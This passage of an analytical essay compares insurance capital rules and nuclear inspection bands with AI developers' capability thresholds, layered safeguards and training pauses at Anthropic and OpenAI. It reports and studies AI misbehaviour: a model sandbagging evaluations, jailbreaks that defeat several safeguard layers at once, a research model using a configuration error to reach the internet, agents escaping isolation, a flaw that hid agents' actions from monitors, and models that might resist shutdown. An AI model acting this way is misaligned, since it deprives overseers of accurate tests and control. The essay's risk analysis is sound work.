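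That margin covers growth between tests. To cover errors in measurement as well, a developer could borrow the insurers' 1-in-200 standard. Suppose it believes that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 out of 100 on a test of laboratory knowledge. The limit could be

Limit = 60 − (e + g × t + 2.58 × s)

Here e is the number of points better prompting might add to the score, g is the number of points the model gains each month, t is the number of months until the next test, and s is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the score. If random errors follow a bell curve, the score has about a 0.5% chance of being too low by more than 2.58 standard errors. With e = 6, g = 2, t = 3 and s = 4, the margin is 6 + 6 + 10.3, or about 22 points, and the developer should act at a score of 38.

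The danger point of 60 is hard to justify because it is only the developer's estimate. METR notes beside its lists of cyber and biological tests that the scores don't map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm. If the estimate is typically wrong by 15 points, the combined standard error is √(4² + 15²), or about 15.5, so the margin grows to 52 points and the limit falls to 8. A capable model would almost certainly score above 8, so the developer would have to treat every new model as dangerous or accept a smaller margin.

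### Errors that a margin leaves in place

A margin protects against errors of roughly the size the developer expected. In one of METR's hypothetical scenarios, a model deliberately does badly in tests and hides its abilities until it is in use. If a model that could score 70 recognises the test and scores 20, its score is well below the limit of 38, and the 22-point margin doesn't help.

More testing could make this worse. If the developer ran the test four times as often, the standard error would halve to 2, the margin would shrink to about 17 points and the limit would rise to 43. The model would still score 20, and the developer would be more confident in a wrong result. The same thing happens when a test measures the wrong skill, for example if it uses written questions about laboratory work when the obstacle is doing the work by hand.

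A 22-point margin gives no protection if the test measures the wrong skill, whereas an insurer's €120 million of own funds pays the first €120 million of unexpected claims even if its storm model is just as wrong.

A developer can do better by combining measures with different weaknesses. To judge whether a model is automating AI research, METR's hypothetical developer would combine public benchmarks with staff surveys, the share of code that AI writes, and experiments that compare people's work with and without the model. To fool all of these, a model would have to do badly in tests and work badly for the company's researchers for months. If the measures disagree, the developer knows that at least one of them is wrong.

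### Safeguards that fail together

A developer can also accept that any one safeguard will sometimes fail and put another behind it. Suppose it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs a filter on the answers. If each fails for 1 dangerous request in 10, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

Independent means that the filter is no more likely to fail when the training has failed. If each layer fails 1 time in 10, three independent layers would all fail together 1 time in 1,000, and four would 1 time in 10,000.

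A shared weakness changes the result completely. Suppose that 2% of dangerous requests use a trick that gets past every layer, and that each layer on its own still fails 10% of the time. For the remaining 98% of requests, each layer then fails about 8.2% of the time, and the chance that all n layers fail is

P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082ⁿ

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared weakness |
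|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 38 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |

However many layers the developer adds, the chance that they all fail will never be less than 1 in 50. Nuclear engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators, which were meant to back one another up.

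AI safeguards could plausibly fail together for several reasons. METR lists two tricks that may get past both refusal training and filters: rephrasing a harmful request so that it looks innocent, and splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, perhaps among several models. A mistake inside the company, such as one faulty setting, could also switch off several layers that an attacker would otherwise have to defeat separately. Anthropic warned investors that classifiers and monitoring systems may be circumvented, outdated or "inadvertently disabled", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

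Developers' growing use of their own models may create a deeper common cause of failure. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic has also acknowledged that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports. METR describes the worst version, in which a model does most of a company's research and has written most of the software that oversees it. None of this shows that Anthropic's present safeguards share a flaw, since people and other tools may catch errors in the code. But if related models do the work, check it and write the checking software, it would be wrong to multiply their failure rates as though they were independent.

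A developer can measure part of this dependence by trying the same attacks on each layer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attacks get past the training and 100 get past the filter. If the layers failed independently, about 10 attacks would get past both. If 60 do, the joint failure rate is about 1 in 17 and the layers share a weakness. The joint rate would be useful to publish because outside testers could repeat the measurement, though it would cover only the attacks that the testers had thought of.

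Unlike storms, attackers can also keep trying until they find a weak point. If each attempt independently has a 1-in-100 chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Monitoring therefore limits the number of attempts as well as adding another factor to multiply. It works best with identity checks, which stop a banned user from opening another account. METR's imaginary developer would require such checks before giving anyone access to a model's advanced biological or hacking abilities, but METR cautions that a ban may come only after significant harm.

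Safeguards outside the company are more likely to be independent. For example, a firm that makes DNA to order screens orders with its own software, which a faulty setting at Anthropic would not affect. But a model that could design DNA fragments to evade that screening might defeat both the developer's safeguards and the DNA firm's for the same customer.

### Limits that firms state in time

British financial supervisors already use a limit measured in time instead of capital. Since 2022 the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, have required banks, larger insurers and some other firms to set impact tolerances. A firm identifies its important services, such as paying pensions, and states how long each could be disrupted before the harm became intolerable. It may add other measures, such as the number of customers affected,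 but it must always state a time. Firms had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible disruptions.

Suppose an insurer pays 40,000 pensions a month and sets a tolerance of two days for any interruption. It lists the staff, computers and suppliers that the payments depend on, then works out what would happen if it lost its main data centre. If recovery would take five days, another €50 million of own funds would not help a pensioner whose rent is due tomorrow. The insurer has to build a backup system or find another way to make the payments.

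The insurer does not need to know how likely it is to lose the data centre, because the supervisors tell firms to assume that the disruption has happened. That makes the method attractive for AI, where the probabilities are the hardest numbers to estimate. A developer could set a limit on how long a safeguard may be off without anyone noticing. If Anthropic had set that limit at one day, the eleven months in which its classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations would have breached it, and nobody would have needed to estimate the chance that a contractor was making a weapon. But the limit would only restrict exposure, and even one day might be too long, because a model can give a dangerous answer in minutes.

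Developers also need time to fix problems, and fast progress can leave them too little. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". A developer could then get more time only by halting training or deployment. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has done this on a small scale, delaying the training of one powerful model over security concerns. The developer's equivalent of an impact tolerance would then be the longest halt it could withstand.

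### How long Anthropic could afford to halt

An amendment of 10 November 2026 to Anthropic's filings for its share sale put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150–175 billion of possible payments whose amounts are not fixed, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

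Anthropic would owe much of this even if it left the computers idle. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless of use, although it pays only as they deliver the capacity. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the firm commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, and says that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that figure. The estimates use different definitions, but together they suggest that Anthropic could not avoid paying close to half of the $900.9 billion, and perhaps more.

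Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In November it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, alongside a planned private placement of $26 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale and placement add about $105 billion before fees, for a total of roughly $237 billion, or a quarter of the commitments.

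The table shows estimates of how long the money would last if Anthropic paid every commitment on schedule from October 2026. The payments would total $70.7 billion in the first year and average about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. "Half" means half the revenue rate of the third quarter of 2026, or about $34 billion a year.

| Revenue during the halt | June cash only | June cash and new shares |
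|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Half | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |

The estimates leave out salaries, marketing and other costs, which were about $7.6 billion a quarter based on Observer's percentages. Counting them in full would cut the 2.4 years to about 1.9, though some, such as commissions to companies that resell Claude, would fall along with sales. The money would last longer if Anthropic could cancel half of its commitments. Either way, Anthropic could pay its bills through a complete halt of several months, unlike a firm with much less cash.

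A long halt would be harder to recover from than the table suggests. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, which also cites an estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If Anthropic stopped training for a year while its competitors continued, it would be selling old models against newer and cheaper ones.

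Anthropic also needs growth just to meet its commitments. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year, far less than the $117 billion a year that falls due after September 2027. Some of its funding also depends on growth. Broadcom, which supplies its chips, has agreed to buy up to $42 billion of convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares, to help cover lease payments. If Anthropic misses the revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at a discount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. A halt could therefore make borrowing more expensive just when the company needed to borrow.

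Stopping training for a few weeks would probably be much cheaper than stopping sales. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, who brought in $16.3 billion. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply and that all its work runs on one shared pool, so it could use some of the idle training capacity to serve them and might even earn more for a while. Stopping sales would cut its income at once and could disrupt customers, including any British bank that relied on Claude to stay within its own impact tolerances. However, stopping training would only address dangers in models still being trained, not in a model that customers are already using.

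Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, EconoTimes reports. About 1 outcome in 10 would be worse than that scenario, compared with 1 year in 200 for an insurer. The scenario concerns weak demand, and Amodei did not say whether it allows for a voluntary halt. A developer could publish the number of months for which it could stop selling its newest models and still pay its debts, and auditors could check that number against its accounts without expertise in biology or hacking.

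A halt comes closest of the buffers to the breadth of own funds, because a developer can switch off a model for a reason nobody foresaw. It still works only if someone notices the problem in time and switching off the model ends the harm. Anthropic has warned that models could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News. If thieves had already copied a model onto their own computers, stopping all of Anthropic's training and sales would not affect the copy.

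## What a breached requirement obliges a firm and its supervisor to do

A developer with enough money to survive a halt still has to decide when to stop, and it may decide too late or not at all. Solvency II makes much of that decision in advance for European insurers. It sets two levels of own funds, and an insurer that falls below either one has a fixed time to recover.

### Two levels and two deadlines

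An insurer must inform its supervisor as soon as it observes that its own funds no longer cover the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), or that they may fall short within three months. Under Article 138 of the directive, which appears in EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement*, it then has two months to submit a realistic recovery plan for the supervisor to approve. Within six months of observing the breach, it must either restore its own funds or reduce its risks so that its own funds cover the SCR again. The supervisor may extend this deadline by three months.

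The coastal insurer from the earlier examples had own funds of €110 million after the smaller storm, against an SCR of €120 million. If it noticed the breach on 1 March, it would have to submit a plan by 1 May and close the €10 million gap by 1 September, or by 1 December with the extension. It could sell new shares, or buy reinsurance that brought its SCR down to €110 million.

According to Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024), EIOPA expects the plan to reflect how far the insurer has fallen below the SCR and how long its weakness may last. The insurer should also assess whether each measure is feasible and set a timeline for each step.

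The deadlines run from the day somebody observes the breach, which may be long after it began. If the supervisor discovers a breach that the insurer overlooked, for instance during an inspection, EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on supervisory practices and expectations* counts them from the date in the supervisor's notice. An insurer notified five months after a breach began would therefore have eleven months from the start of the breach to recover, instead of six.

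A market crash could push many insurers below their SCRs at once, and if they all sold shares to reduce their risks, they could make the crash worse. Article 138 therefore lets supervisors extend the recovery period by up to seven years for affected insurers if EIOPA declares an exceptional adverse situation, such as a sharp fall in markets or a major catastrophe. Each insurer must then report every three months, and it loses the extension if it has not made significant progress.

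The directive sets the Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) to cover losses in 85% of years, compared with 99.5% for the SCR. It normally keeps the MCR between 25% and 45% of the SCR, or €30 million to €54 million for the coastal insurer. If the MCR is €45 million, a storm that cost the insurer €160 million would breach it by leaving the insurer with €40 million. The shorter deadlines in Article 139 (in EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Minimum Capital Requirement*) would then apply.

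| | Breach of the SCR | Breach of the MCR |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer informs its supervisor | Immediately | Immediately |
| Insurer submits a plan | Within two months | Within one month |
| Insurer restores cover | Within six months, extendable | Within three months |
| If the insurer fails | Supervisor may take further measures to protect policyholders | Supervisor must withdraw the licence |

The last entry comes from Article 144, which also requires the supervisor to withdraw the licence if the insurer's plan is manifestly inadequate. After either kind of breach, the supervisor may stop the insurer from freely using its assets, but after an SCR breach it may do so only in exceptional circumstances.

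With own funds of €40 million, the insurer still has more than it expects to owe its policyholders, so a supervisor who closes it at that point can probably protect them all.

### How well capital ratios predict failure

These deadlines help policyholders only if an insurer's capital falls below the required level before the insurer fails. Some of the most direct tests of this come from the United States. In 1994 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state supervisors set common standards, introduced a risk-based capital requirement for property insurers, with a formula that gives each insurer a benchmark amount of capital. *Regulatory Solvency Prediction in Property-Liability Insurance* (Cummins, Grace and Phillips, 1998) describes four levels of capital at which the insurer or its supervisor must or may act.

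| Capital as a share of the benchmark | What follows |
|---|---|
| Below 200% | The insurer explains its condition and files a plan to correct it |
| Below 150% | The supervisor must examine the insurer and order corrections if necessary |
| Below 100% | The supervisor may take over or liquidate the insurer |
| Below 70% | The supervisor must seize the insurer |

Cummins, Harrington and Klein (1995), in *Insolvency Experience, Risk-Based Capital, and Prompt Corrective Action in Property-Liability Insurance*, applied the formula to data from 1989 to 1991, before the requirement existed, and followed the insurers until September 1993. Fewer than half of those that failed had ratios low enough to require action under the proposed rules. The formula was also noticeably worse at predicting the failures of large insurers, which cost the most.

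*Risk-Based Capital and Solvency Screening in Property-Liability Insurance* (Grace, Harrington and Klein, 1998) compared the capital ratio with a second NAIC tool, the Financial Analysis and Surveillance Tracking system (FAST). FAST gives an insurer points on about 30 financial ratios and adds them up, so that supervisors know which insurers to examine first. Grace and colleagues found that FAST identified weak insurers better than the capital ratio did. But the test unfairly favored FAST, because the NAIC had chosen its scores after seeing which insurers failed.

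Cummins, Grace and Phillips removed that advantage by using only the 19 ratios that had stayed in the system throughout the period, and FAST still did better. They also measured how many failures the capital ratio missed when the cut-off wrongly flagged 10% of surviving insurers.

| Data from | Failures in the next three years | Surviving insurers in the sample | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
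| 1990 | 44 | 244 | 70.5% |
| 1991 | 48 | 215 | 55% |
| 1992 | 27 | 226 | About 30% |

Even the best of these results would give a supervisor many false alarms, because failures are rare. The NAIC calculated the ratio for about 1,200 insurers. If 44 of them failed and the ratio performed as it did with the 1990 data, it would flag 13 of the 44 and about 116 sound insurers, so about one flagged insurer in ten would fail.

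One cause is that a capital ratio relies on the insurer's own estimate of what it owes. Suppose an insurer reports capital of $60 million against a benchmark of $25 million. Its ratio is 240%, so nobody has to act. If it has underestimated its claims by $40 million, its real capital is $20 million and its real ratio is 80%, low enough for the supervisor to take over the insurer. Cummins, Harrington and Klein found that the part of the formula that covers the risk of underestimating claims, which makes up about half of the industry's total requirement, had virtually no power to predict failure.

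Cummins, Grace and Phillips simulated each insurer's payments and income over 20 years in seven scenarios, some with heavier claims or falling share prices. Adding the results to the other measures improved the predictions, though only modestly with the 1991 data. With the 1992 data, the capital ratio alone did better than the simulation alone. A European insurer's ORSA resembles the simulation more than the ratio, since it also covers risks beyond the coming year. *Empirical Evidence on the Value of Group‐Level Financial Information*, a later study, points out that capital ratios and FAST scores use data on single companies, but most American property insurers belong to groups, and a group's troubles can bring down a company that looks healthy.

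These studies tested an American formula on insurers from more than 30 years ago, so they cannot show how well the SCR predicts failure today. Their data have one advantage over newer data, because the insurers were not yet managing their ratios to satisfy the rule. Once a rule is in force, an insurer that falls below the required level, raises capital and survives will look like a false alarm, even if the rule saved it.

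A capital requirement can be a useful trigger for intervention even if it predicts insurers' failures poorly. The NAIC keeps the FAST scores secret so that insurers cannot adjust their accounts to get good ones, and a law could hardly oblige an insurer to act on a score it cannot see. The capital levels are public and give the supervisor legal grounds to intervene. Cummins, Harrington and Klein argue that such levels may also make supervisors act sooner when others press them to delay, which matters because critics had accused American supervisors of tolerating weak insurers in the 1980s.

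### Colour bands for nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, uses a probabilistic estimate, core damage frequency, as a trigger. This is the expected number of times a year that a reactor's core would overheat badly enough to damage its fuel. To estimate it, engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a power cut, trace the failures of pumps, generators and operators that would then lead to core damage, and add up the frequencies of all these sequences.

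Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 25 years on average, and its backup generators all fail to start on 1 such occasion in 2,000. This sequence contributes

0.04 × 0.0005 = 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years

An inspector then finds that a maintenance error has disabled one generator, and that the chance of the others failing is 1 in 200. While the fault lasts, the frequency is 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.0002 a year. The NRC considers the increase, adjusted for how long the fault lasted. If that was 30 days, the result is

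(0.0002 − 0.00002) × 30/365 ≈ 0.000015, or about 1 in 68,000

The NRC gives each inspection finding a colour according to the size of this increase, and the colour determines its response.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Usual response to a single finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The plant corrects the fault and the NRC continues its routine inspections |
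| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC makes an extra inspection to check that the plant has found the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The NRC makes a broader inspection, which covers whether the same cause affects other systems |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The NRC inspects safety and management across the plant and may order changes |

The faulty generator would lead to a yellow finding after 30 days, a white one after three days and a green one after one day. Several lesser findings in the same area can trigger a stronger response, and the NRC can order a plant to stay shut if it judges the plant's performance unacceptable.

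The NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant. Its analysts calculate the increase, and the plant's operator can present its own estimate before the NRC decides. Because each band covers a tenfold range, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two often leaves the colour unchanged. A member of the public can petition the NRC to act against a plant, but the NRC may refuse, and American courts generally won't overrule the refusal.

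A fault gets a colour only after somebody finds it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. NRC staff had suspected a related problem and drafted an order the previous autumn to shut the plant for inspection, but the NRC let it run until February after the operator objected. The NRC gave the damage a severe rating, red, in 2003, more than a year after the period when the plant was most dangerous.

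The NRC also gives colours to faults in emergency planning and radiation protection, where there is no change in core damage frequency to calculate. It rates these faults against written criteria, such as whether a plant could still carry out a particular part of its emergency plan. An AI regulator could do the same for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate.

### Who can make an AI developer stop

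Capability thresholds work like the levels in a capital requirement, since crossing one is supposed to change what the developer does. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once went further and committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

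One argument for the change is that a pause by one developer may only hand the lead to less careful ones. But the new condition depends on how Anthropic's models compare with its rivals', and Anthropic makes that comparison itself. Solvency II also relaxes its deadlines when many insurers are in trouble, but EIOPA declares the emergency and each insurer has to show progress every three months.

OpenAI kept a firmer rule and had to apply it. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its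 upcoming model Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The reasons included the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

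OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. It also had experts test the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. It then weighed all this evidence together, because words such as "many" in its definition of Critical do not set a pass mark.

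In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not announce what refusal rate or attack rate would have delayed the release.

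The next pause was a response to an incident in September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI then closed off those routes.

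On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses that a pilot review had found earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

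These pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept delay without an outside order. OpenAI has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its models now need a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees to public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. All of these people answer to OpenAI or its parent foundation. A White House official told Axios that the government learned of the August delay only because OpenAI chose to inform it.

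The American government showed in June that it can stop a model from being used. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

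Anthropic disputed how serious this was. In its own tests, several older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one attack that Fable 5 had demonstrated. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

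The government had the power to act but, as Anthropic complained, there was no agreed standard for when to use it. Anthropic and several partners have begun to draft one. It would score each way around a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easy it is to find. The scores would not measure the probability of an attack, but a government could set a response for each level, as the NRC does with its colours.

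| Trigger | Who measures | Who decides what follows | Can an outsider compel action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR and MCR | The insurer, by a method that the law sets or the supervisor approves | The supervisor, within deadlines set by law | Yes, and the supervisor can withdraw the licence |
| Nuclear colour bands | The NRC | The NRC | Yes, and the NRC can keep a plant shut |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not under the policy |
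| OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not under the framework |
| Export controls of June 2026 | The US government, using Amazon's findings | The US government | Yes, but without a level fixed in advance |

### What a trigger needs besides a number

OpenAI has since proposed a number that the whole industry could use. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared capability thresholds, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Before building a model beyond a threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, and at the first threshold that would mostly mean showing that it can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model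 gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. Developers can calculate perplexity often and with little computation. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare across laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code.

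Even with better measurement, the proposal would lack most of what makes the SCR work as a trigger. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play. If a developer crossed one without adequate safeguards, it would have no deadline for producing a plan, and nobody would be responsible for approving the plan. An outside auditor could report the breach, but the developer could keep training unless a law gave somebody the power to stop it.

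A trigger also has to specify what happens while a breach is still in dispute. The insurer's licence depends on restoring cover within three months, so a long dispute works against the insurer. OpenAI has a similar rule for its own monitoring. When its system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law could treat capability thresholds the same way. A developer that could not rule out that a model had crossed one would have to notify a regulator within a day and limit the model to isolated testing until the regulator was satisfied.

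That rule would produce false alarms, and an unnecessary pause could cost a developer far more than a recovery plan costs an insurer. A regulator could reduce the cost by making the first response mild, as the NRC does, and reserving a halt for repeated or serious breaches. But it could not wait as long as an insurance supervisor does, because an insurer can spend six months below its SCR and still pay its customers, while a model that escapes its developer's control could do serious harm on the first day.

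The rule would also need conditions for restarting. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. Outsiders can't judge whether six weeks was enough without knowing what the delay was meant to achieve. An insurer's recovery ends when its own funds cover its SCR again. OpenAI could have had a comparable test in September if a law had required METR or another outside body to verify its repairs before it resumed training.

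## Comparing one firm's risk with another's

An insurer that breaches its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) has to return to compliance regardless of how its competitors are doing. But a supervisor deciding which insurer to inspect first needs to compare them. The solvency ratio, which is an insurer's own funds divided by its SCR, allows that comparison between firms of very different sizes. The coastal insurer from the earlier examples has own funds of €200 million and an SCR of €120 million, so its ratio is 167%. A much larger group with own funds of €1,800 million and an SCR of €1,200 million has a ratio of only 150%.

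### What has to be the same

The two ratios are comparable only because Solvency II sets how both insurers calculate them. The table shows how the coastal insurer's ratio would change if the insurer could alter one rule at a time. The calculations assume that losses follow a bell curve and are independent from year to year, that the insurer's liabilities all fall due in ten years, and that the value of those liabilities does not affect the SCR.

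| Rule that changes | Own funds | Requirement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €200 million | €120 million | 167% |
| The requirement covers a 1-in-100 year, not a 1-in-200 year | €200 million | €108 million | 185% |
| The requirement covers three years, not one | €200 million | €208 million | 96% |
| The insurer discounts its liabilities at 3.5% a year, not 3% | €238 million | €120 million | 198% |

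The insurer's business is the same in every row.

Even with these rules fixed, ratios above 100% are hard to compare. At exactly 100%, every insurer has a 1-in-200 chance of losing more than its own funds, if its calculation is right. At 150%, the chance depends on how the insurer's losses are distributed. It is about 1 in 18,000 if they follow a bell curve, but about 1 in 450 if doubling the size of a large loss makes it only four times rarer, as can happen with catastrophes.

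Solvency II also makes insurers report in prescribed templates, so a supervisor can find the charge for catastrophe risk, for example, in the same place for every insurer. Common European templates for internal models arrived only at the end of 2023, according to EIOPA (2024). The public can read each insurer's SCR and own funds in its yearly report, and supervisors review the calculations behind them.

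### Different charges for the same portfolio

Internal models make comparison harder because each insurer builds its own. Every year, EIOPA has insurers run their models on the same imaginary investments to see how far the results agree. EIOPA's *YE2022 Comparative Study on Market and Credit Risk Modelling* (2024) covered 20 insurers and insurance groups from seven countries, which held nearly all the euro investments of European insurers whose approved models cover these risks.

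EIOPA made 11 combinations of simplified liabilities with portfolios of bonds, shares and property. In each, assets exceeded liabilities by about 13% of total assets, the average for European insurers. Each participant reported how much of that surplus it would lose in a 1-in-200 year. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of these losses ranged from 3.8% to 9.7% of total assets, depending on the combination.

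For an insurer with €1,000 million of assets and €130 million of own funds, the smallest gap between models' charges is €38 million. If the insurer had no other risks, and one model gave a charge of €80 million and another €118 million, its solvency ratio would be 163% under the first and 110% under the second. With the largest gap, €97 million, the second ratio would be 73%, which would breach the SCR. Real ratios probably differ by less, because the study leaves out tax and the way other risks, such as storms, offset market losses. EIOPA warns against using the results to judge whether a particular insurer is solvent.

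Some of the disagreement comes from modelling choices that the ratio doesn't show. Solvency II sets a one-year horizon, but 14 participants modelled it as a sudden shock to today's balance sheet, while five modelled how the balance sheet would develop over the year. The remaining participant modelled that development for credit risk only. The five adjusted their results for the study, so the published gaps may understate the effect of this choice.

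Firms also value their liabilities differently. Insurers may apply a volatility adjustment, which changes the interest rate used to value liabilities when the extra return on riskier bonds changes. Eight participants did not use it, three held it constant in their models, and nine let it move with the modelled market. In those nine models, a fall in bond prices also reduces the value of the liabilities, which offsets part of the loss. When EIOPA gave the nine a portfolio whose assets and liabilities responded almost equally to interest rates, their results were very close, so much of their disagreement elsewhere came from how they modelled a mismatch between the two.

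The study found no sign that internal models generally gave lower charges than the standard formula. For most portfolios, the standard formula's charge was near or below the 25th percentile of the models' charges, partly because the formula did not fully capture the risk of falling interest rates. The gaps are therefore poor evidence that insurers use their models to cut capital.

EIOPA also sees a benefit in variety, because different models can fit each insurer's business better and make it less likely that all insurers react alike. It asks insurers not to treat the results as a target. If they all moved to the middle of the range, their ratios would look more comparable, but they might all sell the same bonds in a crisis.

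Models can also agree while all omitting the same risk. When EIOPA asked about physical climate damage to property, such as flooding, all 20 participants answered that their models did not explicitly consider it. Comparing their property charges would not have revealed this.

EIOPA (2026) still found "moderate to significant dispersion" in some results from 22 participants, using data from the end of 2024.

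### Counting profits that have not arrived

EIOPA's *Non-Life Underwriting Risk Comparative Study in Internal Models* (2024) looked at 75 insurers' risks from policies such as house and car insurance between 2016 and 2020. It compared capital intensity, the capital charge for a risk divided by a measure of exposure such as premiums. Insurers with similar patterns of profit and loss had notably different capital intensities.

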